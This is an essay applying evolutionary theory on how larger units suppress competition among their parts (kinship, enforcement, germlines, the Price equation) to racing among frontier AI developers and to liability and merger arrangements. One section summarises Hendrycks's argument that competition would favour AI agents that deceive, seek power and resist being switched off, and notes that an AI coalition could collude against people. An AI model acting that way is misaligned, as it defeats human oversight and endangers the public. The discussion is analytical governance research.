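# Major evolutionary transitions as a model for AI governance: how higher-level units suppress competition among their parts

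## What major evolutionary transitions are and how they bear on AI developers

A major evolutionary transition occurs when units that once reproduced on their own become parts of a larger unit, on which natural selection then acts. Animal cells, for example, descend from single-celled ancestors that lived and divided independently, but a liver cell today leaves no descendants outside the body it belongs to. Biologists call the part the lower-level unit and the whole the higher-level unit. The parts may still be able to compete with one another, and if they compete freely, the whole tends to break down. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see a similar problem among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In their view, each company may gain by moving faster and less carefully than the others, while society bears the consequences.

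### The transitions

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gathered these events into one theory in 1995, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. *Early evolution without a tree of life* sets out their list of eight transitions: replicating molecules came together in compartments; independent genes joined into chromosomes; DNA and protein took over from RNA, which had done the work of both; simple microbes gave rise to complex cells; asexual lineages gave rise to sexual populations; single cells formed bodies; solitary animals formed colonies; and primate groups became human societies.

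The step from genes to chromosomes shows the pattern at its simplest. Early genes probably copied themselves separately, so a fast-copying gene could crowd out others in the same primitive cell, even if the cell needed them to live. Genes on one chromosome copy together, and Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls the chromosome a "conflict-mediating institution". A long chromosome takes more time to copy than a loose gene, which should put it at a disadvantage, but he points to models in which chromosomes spread anyway because linkage ends the competition inside the cell and makes daughter cells more likely to get a full set of genes.

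Complex cells, the kind that make up animals, plants and fungi, arose when one microbe took in another. Descendants of the inner microbe survive as mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and cannot reproduce outside it. Bodies began when daughter cells stayed together after division, and insect colonies began when offspring stayed to help their parents. In the most specialised termites, the workers are sterile and the queen has lost the ability to rear her own young. Rainey, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares these levels to Russian dolls, with bees inside the colony, cells inside the bee, and mitochondria and chromosomes inside the cell.

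Other entries on the 1995 list, such as sex and the genetic code, changed how living things store and pass on information without turning independent organisms into parts of a larger one. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, therefore restrict the term "major evolutionary transition" to cases that meet two conditions: the former individuals can now replicate only as part of the group, and so little conflict remains among them that the group behaves like a single organism.

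Whether human society belongs on the list is much more contested. People depend heavily on one another, but they still have their own children and compete over almost everything else, and West and colleagues judge that humans fail both conditions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports the same objection from other critics. Szathmáry kept the human step in his 2015 revision, arguing that language allowed large groups of non-relatives to negotiate a division of labour. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) introduce a journal issue devoted to the question. They describe proposals that place the transition among early human bands, in the first farming villages or in a future union of people and AI, and give the last word to McShea, who argues that no such transition has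 happened, is happening or is likely soon. The comparison with AI developers can hold even if the human step is rejected, because it requires only that an institution can suppress harmful competition among its members, a far weaker condition than society being an organism.

### Selection at two levels

Natural selection can act on the members of a group and on whole groups at the same time, and the two levels can favor opposite traits. *Levels of Selection* (Wilson 1989) gives an example with two groups of 100 individuals. Some individuals are altruists. Each altruist helps one randomly chosen member of its group have five extra offspring, and has one fewer itself. The rest are cheaters, which receive help but give none. Biologists use the word "cheater" without implying intention. If nobody helped, every individual would have ten offspring. Offspring are the same type as their parents.

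| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per cheater | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

Cheaters do better than altruists inside each group, so the altruists' share falls in both. Their share of the two groups combined still rises, from 50% to 51.6%, because the second group has more altruists and grows fast enough to outweigh what altruists lose within it. The Price equation, a general formula for how traits change in frequency, separates the change within groups from the change between groups exactly.

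The altruists' share depends heavily on how the individuals are sorted. If Wilson's 200 individuals formed two evenly mixed groups, the share would drop to 47.8%, since neither group would outgrow the other. If all the altruists were in one group and all the cheaters in the other, it would climb to 58.3%, because no altruist would share a group with a cheater. The gain is also easily lost. Wilson notes that it makes sense to add the two groups together only if their members later mix or compete to found new groups. If the groups stayed separate, both would lose altruists every generation until none remained.

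Another way to protect the altruists would be to remove the cheaters' advantage. In either group, a cheater produces about 1.05 more offspring than an altruist. Any arrangement that reduced each cheater's offspring by that amount would leave the difference between the groups as the only thing for selection to act on. Biologists call such an arrangement a conflict mediator, meaning a trait or rule that reduces selection among the parts and so strengthens selection on the whole.

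### Why the parts do not ruin the whole

Wilson's example makes it puzzling that bodies and beehives exist. A large animal contains an enormous number of cells, and one that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more copies of itself in that body, whatever the effect on the animal. Cells also go through many more generations than animals do, which gives fast-dividing cells more opportunities to spread. Yet such runaway growth seldom kills an animal before it can breed.

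According to Szathmáry, a transition can succeed only if the higher level somehow constrains evolution at the lower one. *The selfish ribosome* describes selection among the parts as largely but not completely suppressed after a transition, and gives the example of the checkpoints that control when a cell may divide.

West and colleagues give active suppression a much smaller role. A body grows from a single cell, so its cells start out genetically identical, and the insect societies that completed the transition began as the families of single mothers or of pairs that mated for life. They argue that these conditions left little competition to suppress. Their main exception is policing in bees, ants and wasps, whose workers destroy other workers' eggs. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has likewise argued that conflict played a minimal part in the origin of the transitions. Bourke (2023), in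 *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for bodies but rejects it for colonies, where offspring could gain by replacing the founding queen. He adds that the first bodies were free of conflict partly because earlier mechanisms had brought selfish genes under control.

This dispute matters for AI governance because AI companies are not clones or siblings. If harmony in nature comes mostly from kinship, the useful precedents are limited to cases in which something actively restrains partners whose interests differ. For example, squid eject symbiotic bacteria that fail to produce light for them, and legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that serve them better. West and colleagues doubt that such sanctions suppress competition enough to carry two species through a full transition. But sanctions may still keep a partnership going without making it one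 organism, and that would be enough for governing an industry.

### From AI systems to AI developers

Much of the discussion of AI in these terms goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. It starts from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three. Many developers build many different systems, new systems reuse the designs and data of old ones, and users adopt some more widely than others. (Whether this makes AI development Darwinian in a strict sense is a separate question.)

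The traits that help AI systems compete then spread, and Hendrycks expects competition among companies and militaries to reward harmful ones. An AI agent told never to break the law has fewer options than a rival's agent told not to get caught. A firm that keeps people checking its AI's decisions is slower than one that doesn't. Over many generations of systems, such choices would favour agents that deceive, gather power and resist being switched off, even if nobody wanted those traits. Careful developers would not solve the problem by themselves, since less careful ones could outcompete them. The pressure is greater for militaries, because commanders who see certain defeat without autonomous weapons may rationally use them despite a 10% chance of losing control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and says that competition among systems from many developers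 determines which traits become common.

Some of Hendrycks's remedies lie inside the AI system, such as better training objectives and an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions. His institutional remedies include a coalition of AI systems that would act jointly, with human help, against any system trying to dominate the rest. He calls it a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes, and models it on how members of human groups band together against a would-be tyrant. He concedes that the coalition would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people. He also proposes regulation like that of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft before they enter service, and treaties like those for arms control. Finally, he urges companies and nations to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure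 itself. Of his proposals, this comes closest to what a conflict mediator does in biology.

In Hendrycks's argument, the units under selection are mainly the AI systems. A comparison with the major transitions can instead treat the developers as the parts and the society affected by the results, or more narrowly the industry, as the higher-level unit. The within-group competition is then racing at the expense of safety. A developer that cuts its testing short reaches customers sooner and draws money and researchers away from a more careful rival, while the damage from a serious failure would fall on everyone. A regulator, an industry body or a treaty could suppress this competition. Ordinary rivalry over price or quality does not count as cheating on this reading, because developers do not gain from it by shifting harm onto the rest of the group.

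By late 2026 that rivalry is intense, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all competing to offer the most capable model. Competition makes restraint hard to keep up, though it does not by itself prove that anyone is neglecting safety. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, much as an altruist does in a group of cheaters. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

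### Explaining suppression and designing it

The biology might support two claims about governance, which need different evidence. The modest claim is that it explains which conditions a group, and the mechanism suppressing competition within it, must meet before cheating stops benefiting the cheater. Biologists can check this explanation against hives, cells and chromosomes. An analyst could then ask whether the same conditions hold for a proposed AI regulator, for instance whether it could detect a developer that skips its safety tests, and whether the penalty would exceed the developer's gain from skipping them.

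The bolder claim is that the biology shows how to design a suppressor. Wilson leans toward this claim in *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*. The rule, which Wilson names after the biologist George Williams, holds that adaptations of a whole group require selection among groups, and that selection within groups tends to undermine those adaptations. Wilson hopes that understanding the rule will help readers "evolve cooperative systems that do not currently exist".

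That goes well beyond the modest claim, because nobody designed the mechanisms in nature. Selection produced them from variation among a great many groups, most of which left no descendants. There is one frontier AI industry, or at most a few national ones, and a society cannot risk looking for a working regulator by letting the badly governed ones perish. But designers have foresight, which selection lacks. West and colleagues point out that a mechanism for repressing competition evolves only if it brings an immediate benefit. Leaf-cutter ants weed foreign strains out of their fungus gardens because mixed strains lower the current harvest, and the closer alignment between ant and fungus over evolutionary time is a by-product. A legislature can adopt a rule for a benefit ten years away, but unlike the ants, it has to get the rule past companies that can see what they would lose.

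## Related and unrelated partners: two ways a higher-level unit forms

How much competition a group has to suppress depends on who its members are. In 1997 the biologist David Queller divided the major transitions into two types. Fraternal transitions join relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of a body or the bees of a colony. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners of different kinds, such as the microbes that merged into the first complex cell. Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, a later set of lecture slides, contrasts the two:

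| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Alike and exchangeable | Unlike and not exchangeable |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Reproduction | Some members give it up | No partner gives it up |
| Control of conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

Relatives that form a group benefit at first only from its size. A clump of algal cells, for instance, is harder for a predator to eat than a single cell. The members specialise later. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, give the example of the alga *Volvox*, in which some cells swim while others reproduce, two jobs that one cell cannot do together for long. Unrelated partners are already specialists when they meet, so each can use the other's abilities from the start.

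### Clones and families

Specialisation among relatives often leaves some of them sterile, which looks like a bad bargain for the sterile ones. But a worker bee's siblings carry many of the same genes as the worker, so it can pass those genes on by raising siblings instead of offspring. Relatedness, written *r*, measures the overlap. Within a family it is the chance that two individuals share a gene through common descent. More generally, it is the degree to which a member's trait predicts the trait of its group. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, helping spreads when

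*r*(siblings) × *b* > *r*(offspring) × *c*

where *b* is the number of extra siblings a helper raises and *c* is the number of its own offspring it gives up.

In a clone, a member's relatedness (*r*) is 1 both to its siblings and to its own offspring. In a family whose parents mate for life, both values average ½. Because the two values are equal in each case, selection favors helping whenever it adds more siblings than the offspring the helper gives up. If the mother took a new mate for every offspring, the helper's siblings would be half-siblings, with an *r* of ¼, and it would have to raise more than two of them for each offspring it gave up. West and colleagues argue that a larger benefit cannot fully make up for lower relatedness. It might be enough to make members help, but they would still disagree about whose offspring the group should raise.

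Most animals restore the relatedness among their cells (*r*) to 1 in every generation by starting life as a single cell. A selfish mutant cell may spread within one body, but an egg that carries the mutation grows into a body made entirely of selfish cells, which does badly against other bodies. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has no single-cell bottleneck when it forms a group, because its cells live alone and then gather. Some form a stalk that lifts the others into the air as spores, and the stalk cells die. Howe and colleagues give the average relatedness in these groups as 0.98, yet some lineages still cheat by getting more than their share of cells into the spores.

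The bottleneck is not essential, however. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, often reproduces by budding, and some laboratory strains of flatworm have reproduced for decades only by splitting in two, yet appear to function as well as strains that lay eggs. In a comparison of 138 species, summarised in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe, 2024), the bottleneck did not explain why some lineages evolved more complex bodies than others.

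### The mitochondrion

The mitochondrion descends from a bacterium that was unrelated to the cell that took it in, so kinship cannot explain their partnership. They stay together because each depends on the other. The mitochondrion supplies most of the cell's usable energy, and the cell makes nearly all the proteins that the mitochondrion needs. Most of the bacterium's genes have disappeared or moved to the cell nucleus. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reports that the mitochondria of most animals keep only a dozen or so genes.

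The partners also share a route into the next generation. A mitochondrion normally reaches a new animal only inside an egg, so one that harms its host's reproduction also harms its own. Biologists call this vertical transmission, as opposed to horizontal transmission, in which a partner can move to an unrelated host. West and colleagues note that when parasitic bacteria have evolved into helpful partners, they have tended to lose the horizontal route.

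Vertical transmission does not end competition among the many mitochondria in one cell. As Klucnika and Ma (2019) explain in *A battle for transmission*, this competition can favour the mitochondrial genome that copies itself best, even if that genome makes the animal less fit. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* reports experiments on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in which the share of a selfish mitochondrial genome rose steadily as the worms grew.

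Inheritance from one parent, usually the mother, limits the damage a fast-copying mitochondrial variant can do. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, the variant would mix with normal mitochondria in every new embryo, crowd them out, and enter another family at the next mating. It could spread through a population while weakening every animal that carried it. When only mothers pass mitochondria on, the variant stays in one female line and declines if that line does badly. This fits Queller's scheme well. The union of mitochondrion and nucleus is egalitarian, but he classes the mitochondria within a cell as a fraternal group, and inheritance from one parent keeps them closely related.

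Whether inheritance from one parent evolved for this reason is uncertain. Christie, Schaerf and Beekman (2015), in *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria*, object that under realistic assumptions, earlier models of the conflict theory did not show inheritance from one parent replacing inheritance from both. They suggest that mixing mitochondria is itself harmful, since mice with two different but normal types developed physical and behavioural abnormalities. In their model, cells with mixed mitochondria were less fit, and a gene for inheritance from one parent was introduced into 1% of the sex cells of one mating type. When mutations in the mitochondria were otherwise harmless, that gene always took over, even if mixing reduced the cell's fitness only slightly.

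Ågren, Davies and Foster built a model in which conflict between organelles is enough to make inheritance from one parent spread. They also point to the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, in which one mating type passes on the mitochondria and the other the chloroplasts, perhaps because each organelle caused a separate conflict. If Christie and colleagues are right, this inheritance rule spread for another reason and suppresses competition only as a by-product. It would then be weaker evidence that conflict tends to produce rules that suppress it.

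The rule also created a new conflict. Because pollen does not usually pass mitochondria to offspring, a mitochondrial gene loses nothing by making a plant's male parts sterile, and it gains if the plant then produces more seed. Plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

### How much suppression a transition needs

Ågren, Davies and Foster treat one-parent inheritance as a case of enforcement, which they define as any action that evolves at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour within an alliance. They find enforcement at every level of life, including among genes that share a body. Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome, make up about half of human DNA. American populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* evolved a way to silence one of these, the P element, less than 40 years after it invaded.

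Their shared fate gave the other genes, in their phrase, "a boat to protect", though it had not prevented the conflict. In their model of early genes inside a primitive cell, the genes' common interest in the cell was too weak to make them restrain themselves but strong enough to favour enforcement, which then allowed much more cooperation to evolve. This makes sense if enforcing does a gene little harm, because a gene that restrains only itself gives up its whole advantage and does little for the cell, while a gene that silences cheaters can hold back many at once.

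The case for giving suppression a small role is strongest in fraternal transitions. Boomsma argues from Hamilton's rule that if siblings and offspring are worth the same to every helper, the helpers have nothing to fight over when the transition begins. Bourke replies that this rules out conflict over only one of a young insect's three decisions, whether to stay and help. Becoming a worker still involves conflict, because a larva that becomes one may leave a sister to breed in its place. It then gets nieces and nephews (relatedness *r* of ¼, or ⅜ in bees, ants and wasps) instead of offspring (½).

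Replacing the old queen causes conflict too. The usurper loses nothing by swapping siblings for offspring, but the queen gets grandoffspring (relatedness ¼) instead of offspring (½), and the other workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. In a clone, relatedness is always 1, so the same decisions cause no conflict. Unresolved conflict can be wasteful. In the stingless bee *Melipona beecheii*, larvae choose their own caste, and Queller reports that 15.8% of females become queens and that workers behead nearly all of these queens within a day.

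Bourke also divides a transition into formation, when individuals come together; maintenance, when the group stays stable; and transformation, when its members specialise until the group functions as an individual. He and Boomsma disagree partly about when a transition is complete. By Bourke's account, Boomsma places the transition at the first permanent worker caste, which makes most policing a later refinement. Bourke includes the later growth in complexity and argues that conflict control helped to drive it, because a colony that wastes less on fighting can grow larger, and each worker in a larger colony has less chance of becoming queen. An AI regulator would only need to keep the group stable, which Bourke calls maintenance.

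Researchers disagree about how well enforcement works among unrelated partners. Each generation of bobtail squid takes its light-producing bacteria from seawater, so parents don't pass the bacteria directly to their offspring. Ågren, Davies and Foster conclude that the squid's controls still remove nearly all selfish behaviour, and that enforcement alone can make an alliance as cooperative as a single organism. West and colleagues classify the partnership as a failed transition because the squid can reproduce without the bacteria and enough conflict remains to favour cheats.

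Evidence from figs supports at least a weaker version of the enforcement view. Fig trees can drop fruit in which wasps have laid eggs without pollinating, and the fig species that do this most readily have the most cooperative wasps, though this is a correlation across species. The wider survey also covers only alliances in which biologists have looked for enforcement, as its authors acknowledge, so it cannot show how many alliances work without enforcement.

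### Why AI developers fit neither type

AI developers count as unrelated here because restraint by one company does not predict restraint by the others. Although Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and the leading companies draw on much of the same published research, a developer that delays a model for more testing has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. Developers therefore cannot form a higher-level unit by the fraternal route. Suppressing competition among them may still be possible, since in Steven Frank's model, policing is most favoured when relatedness is low.

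The developers also do not complement one another. The leading general-purpose models do much the same work, and a business can often switch between them without rebuilding its product. Each developer does depend on companies of other kinds, such as chip makers and cloud companies, but closer ties with these suppliers would produce larger competitors rather than unite the existing ones. Some biologists discuss a partnership between people and AI systems as a possible transition, but that too would leave the developers as separate as before.

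Replaceable partners are easier to govern. A legume can starve one strain of root bacteria if another strain can do the same job, and a government can more credibly threaten to shut down a reckless developer if others can serve its customers.

### What could give developers a shared fate

Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe distinguish positive interdependence, in which a benefit to one party also benefits another, from negative interdependence, in which it harms the other. AI developers have both, since one company's success takes customers and researchers from the rest, but a disaster at one company could bring public hostility and new restrictions for all of them. An arrangement between developers can therefore link their successes, their losses or both.

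Suppose, as a simplified example, that five equal developers share a market and one is deciding whether to skip a safety test. Skipping it would win that developer $30 million of profit from the other four, but would add $100 million to the public's expected accident costs.

| Arrangement | Profit gained ($m) | Accident cost borne ($m) | Net gain from skipping ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 30 | 0 | 30 |
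| Each developer pays for its own accidents | 30 | 100 | −70 |
| The five split accident costs | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The five split profits, with no liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The five split profits and accident costs | 0 | 20 | −20 |

Sharing profits removes the prize, because the $30 million just moves between members of the pool. Sharing accident costs leaves the prize in place and can weaken deterrence. A developer that would run the test if it paid for its own accidents will skip it if the other four pay most of the cost. Individual liability looks better in the table, but it fails if an accident costs more than the company can pay.

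A liability pool does give the other four a reason to inspect the fifth developer, expel it or support a regulator, because each now expects to lose $20 million in accident costs on top of its lost business. In Ågren, Davies and Foster's terms, the pool gives them a boat to protect. The US nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators across the country must contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's own insurance covers. A mutual insurer for AI could go further by inspecting its members and charging the riskier ones more, which would restore some of the individual deterrent. It would be little use against a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

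AI developers already share some losses without any contract. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany shut down eight reactors whose owners had no part in it. An accident at one AI company could likewise lead governments to restrict the others, which gives each company an interest in how the others behave. But this shared risk does little to restrain a company tempted to cut corners, because that company considers only the harm to itself. A small accident might even help its rivals by sending them customers. The shared risk also depends on governments restricting careful companies along with the careless one, which is unfair to the careful ones and reduces their reward for taking care.

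Cross-investment links companies' gains as well as their losses, but usually only in part. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. A company with a 10% stake in a rival recovers ten cents of every dollar of profit the rival gains. The stake works like *r* in Hamilton's rule, so holding back pays the investor only if the rival gains more than ten times what the investor gives up. The rival has no such incentive to hold back unless it owns shares in the investor. Large mutual stakes would align the companies' interests more closely, but they would weaken price competition as well as competition at the expense of safety, and competition law may forbid them for that reason.

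Companies that merge share all their gains and losses, so they no longer race each other. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised something close to a merger. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The promise's obvious weakness is that OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival met those conditions.

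A joint international project could do the same across borders, and could also create the complementarity that developers lack. The partners in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, include China, the European Union, Russia and the United States. They build different parts of one machine and share what they learn, but they also run their own fusion programmes. If a joint AI project worked on those terms, the race would continue outside it. A mitochondrion shares its cell's fate because it has no other way to reproduce. Members of a joint project would share the project's fate to the same degree only if they closed their own frontier programmes.

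Of these arrangements, only a merger, a joint project without outside programmes, or very large mutual stakes would tie the developers' successes together closely enough to remove the reason to race. But these would align the developers with one another, not necessarily with the public. A merged company that did not have to pay for accidents could still save money by skipping tests, and a government that depended on it would have no alternative developer.

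## Mathematical models of traits that reduce internal conflict

When partners do not fully share a fate, a conflict mediator has to hold down the competition that remains. The Price equation measures how strong that competition is. The geneticist George Price published it in 1970 and extended it to groups two years later. For two levels it reads:

*W* Δ*q* = Cov(*W*ₛ, *q*ₛ) + E(*W*ₛ × Δ*q*ₛ)

Here *q* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, Δ*q* is the change in that share over one generation, and *W* is the average number of offspring per individual. The subscript *s* marks the same quantities inside a single group. The first term on the right is the covariance between a group's output and its share of cooperators, which is positive when the more cooperative groups leave more offspring per member. The second term is the average change inside the groups, weighted by their output,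 which is negative when defectors (cheaters) outbreed cooperators.

A hypothetical population has two groups of ten cells. In the first, eight cooperators leave three offspring each and two defectors leave four each. In the second, two cooperators leave one each and eight defectors leave two each.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
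| Offspring per cell | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 75% | 11.1% | 52% |

The first group is above average by 0.7 in output and by 0.3 in its share of cooperators, and the second is below average by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The cooperators' share falls by 0.05 within the first group, and multiplying this change by the group's output of 3.2 gives −0.16. The second group also gives −0.16, so the average is −0.16. Adding this to the covariance gives 0.05, and dividing by the average output of 2.5 gives a rise of 0.02 in the cooperators' overall share, from 50% to 52%.

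Suppose a mediator halves the defectors' advantage, so that each leaves half an offspring more than a cooperator in its group. The loss within groups shrinks from 0.16 to 0.08. The covariance grows to 0.255, because the group with more defectors loses more of its output. Cooperators now reach 57.8% in one generation.

A positive covariance can arise even when belonging to a group does nothing for its members. The biologist Richard Michod illustrates this in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* with an example from George Williams. If some herds of deer happen to contain more fast runners than others, those herds may do better, even though each deer would run just as fast alone. Similarly, an industry body for AI developers could look effective because the companies that joined it were already more careful than the rest.

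The equation also covers only one generation at a time. Steven Frank acknowledges in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) that its most abstract form does not contain enough information to follow selection over many generations. Doing that requires a model that specifies how each new mix of cooperators and defectors will reproduce.

### The Michod and Roze model

Michod and Denis Roze published such a model in 1997 to explain how groups of cells become organisms. Each group begins as a single cell that divides to form an adult. One gene determines whether a cell cooperates or defects, and cooperators divide more slowly because helping the group slows their own division. At each division, a cooperator may mutate into a defector. Defectors never mutate back, because Michod and Roze assume that random changes destroy a complex trait far more often than they restore it. The adult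 then releases single cells that start the next generation, and it releases more of them if more of its cells cooperate.

Michod and Roze's model includes a second gene that at first has no effect. Once the population has stabilized, they introduce a rare variant of this gene that changes development. In their best-known run, the variant sets aside a germline, a separate line of cells that divides for less time than the rest of the body and is the only source of new groups.

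The model used a mutation probability of 0.003 per division, a group benefit from cooperation of 30 and a development time of 40. The germline variant shortened the germline's development time by 35, and defectors divided 1.1 times as fast as cooperators. The variant swept through the population within a few dozen generations.

| | Before the germline | After the germline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | Near 0 | Above 0.90 |
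| Heritability of group fitness | About 0.6 | Nearly 1 |
| Loss of cooperators within a cooperative group | About 0.4 | Near 0 |

Heritability here means how closely the success of offspring groups follows that of their parents. It rose so much because a germline gives defectors less time to arise and multiply. In the time a cooperator completes 40 rounds of division, a defector completes 44, so it leaves 2⁴ = 16 times as many descendants. New defectors also keep arising, and by the end they make up about 41% of a group that began with one cooperator. A founding cell drawn at random from that group would therefore often be a defector. In the germline, cooperators complete only five rounds. In that time a defector leaves just 1.4 times as many descendants as a cooperator, and fewer than 2% of the germline cells end up as defectors.

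The variant spreads because it is inherited together with the gene for cooperation. Before it appears, the two terms of the Price equation cancel out because cooperative groups leave just enough extra offspring to replace the cooperators lost within them. Cells that carry both the variant and the gene for cooperation build groups that lose fewer cooperators, so the two genes increase together. While they are increasing, the covariance term outweighs the loss within groups. Eventually the terms cancel out again, but with far more cooperators in the population.

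Michod and Roze concluded in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001) that a group of cooperating relatives also needs adaptations that regulate internal conflict to become an organism. This conflicts with the view of West and colleagues that a body grown from one cell has little competition to suppress. The groups in Michod and Roze's model also grow from one cell, so all of their conflict comes from mutation, and the result depends heavily on the mutation rate. At a rate of one in a million, the same calculation gives about 0.02% defectors instead of 41%.

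Michod and Nedelcu, in *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions*, explain that 0.003 is roughly the mutation rate for the whole genome of a modern microbe. The model applies it to a single gene because that gene stands for every cooperative function a cell could lose, a simplification they call unrealistic. A high rate may describe AI developers better than cells, since a company can drop a safety commitment at any time. But a company can also readopt the commitment, while the model doesn't let a cell regain cooperation once it is lost.

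### Comparing the mediators

The second gene can change almost any rule of development, which lets the same model represent several mediators.

| Mediator | What it changes | Effect on defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Germline | Division time, mutation rate or both, in the cells that found new groups | Few reach the next generation |
| Policing | The advantage of defecting, at a cost to the group | They gain less |
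| Programmed cell death | The division or survival of mutant cells, at a cost to the group | They multiply more slowly or die |
| Lower mutation rate | The chance that a cooperator mutates | Fewer arise |
| Fixed adult size | The size at which the group stops growing | They have less opportunity to spread |

Policing and programmed cell death work only if something can tell a defector from a cooperator. The other three apply to all the cells concerned, whether or not they defect. That makes them harder to evade by concealment, but they also restrict cells that would have cooperated anyway. (Steven Frank's model, in which members of a group pay to police one another, treats policing in more detail.)

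Michod and Nedelcu worked out when programmed cell death can spread, using a development time of 20 and a group benefit of 3. If it imposed no penalty on the group, it would always spread as long as some cells cooperated. They plotted results for penalties between 0.07 and 0.11, or about 2% to 4% of the benefit, and in that range it could spread only under some conditions. Selfish mutations could favour it, and so could mutations that harmed both the cell and the group, though the latter did so only at lower penalties.

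When defectors divided more than about 7% faster than cooperators, cooperation disappeared before the mediator could appear. Programmed cell death then had no cooperation to preserve and only made groups smaller. An industry body that relies on its members' support has a similar problem, because support is likely to be weakest when cutting corners is most profitable. A legislature, by contrast, can act without waiting for the companies to cooperate.

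### Fitness decoupling and counterfactual fitness

At the start of a transition, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Michod and Nedelcu argue that group fitness later becomes decoupled from member fitness. A sterile worker bee, for example, has no offspring, but its sterility does not lower the colony's fitness and probably raises it. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* relates this decoupling to a change in how biologists measure a group's success, from counting the members it produces to counting the new groups it produces.

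Michod now defines decoupling through counterfactual fitness, the fitness that a cell would have if it left its group. A specialised germ cell survives poorly alone and a specialised body cell cannot reproduce, but together they can form a very successful organism. As cells specialise, their counterfactual fitness may fall towards zero while the group's fitness rises. The measure also gives the right result for the deer, because a fast deer keeps its speed when it leaves the herd and so does not depend on the herd for its success.

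Paul Rainey and Silvia De Monte objected in 2014 that this kind of theory describes populations before and after a transition without explaining how selection shifts from cells to groups. Rainey and Kerr had already raised this objection to Michod's model in *Cheats as first propagules* (2010), writing that its groups can leave offspring groups from the beginning, even though the origin of that ability is one of the main things to explain.

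Michod replies that the early groups differ in output only because they contain different mixes of cells. He argues that true group reproduction appears when the second gene changes development and offspring groups come to resemble their parents. This only partly answers the objection. The model explains how group reproduction becomes more faithful, but its groups already grow from single cells and release new ones in the first generation, and heritability is about 0.6 before the germline evolves.

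### An experiment with cheating bacteria

Rainey and Kerr suggested that cheats themselves might have provided the first means of group reproduction. They based the idea on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still glass vial, some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Cheats that live in the mat without making glue then arise and multiply until the mat collapses. But a cheat can swim away, and a descendant that mutates back to making glue can start a new mat.

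Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues tested this idea in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014). In a preliminary trial, 120 separate lines of bacteria had to alternate between mats and cheats, and all died out by the sixth generation. For the main experiment, the researchers arranged 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population, which created selection among lines.

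Each generation lasted nine days. A mat had six days to grow and produce cheats. The researchers then moved only the cheats to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce glue-making cells that could found the next mat. A second set of 120 lines followed the same schedule, except that the researchers removed the cheats and passed on only glue-making cells. After ten generations they compared the evolved bacteria with their ancestors:

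| | Mats left as offspring | Cells in each mat |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats founded the next generation | Increased | Decreased |
| Researchers removed the cheats | Increased | Increased |

When the researchers removed the cheats, the lines improved because their individual cells became better competitors. Cheats also appeared later and in fewer lines, which suggests that the bacteria had begun to evolve their own ways of suppressing them. When cheats founded the next generation, the lines improved by switching between the two cell types more reliably. In one population, a mutation in the gene *mutS* raised the mutation rate, which made a repetitive stretch of DNA in another gene grow and shrink easily. Each change in its length turned glue production on or off, so cheating became a stage in a life cycle.

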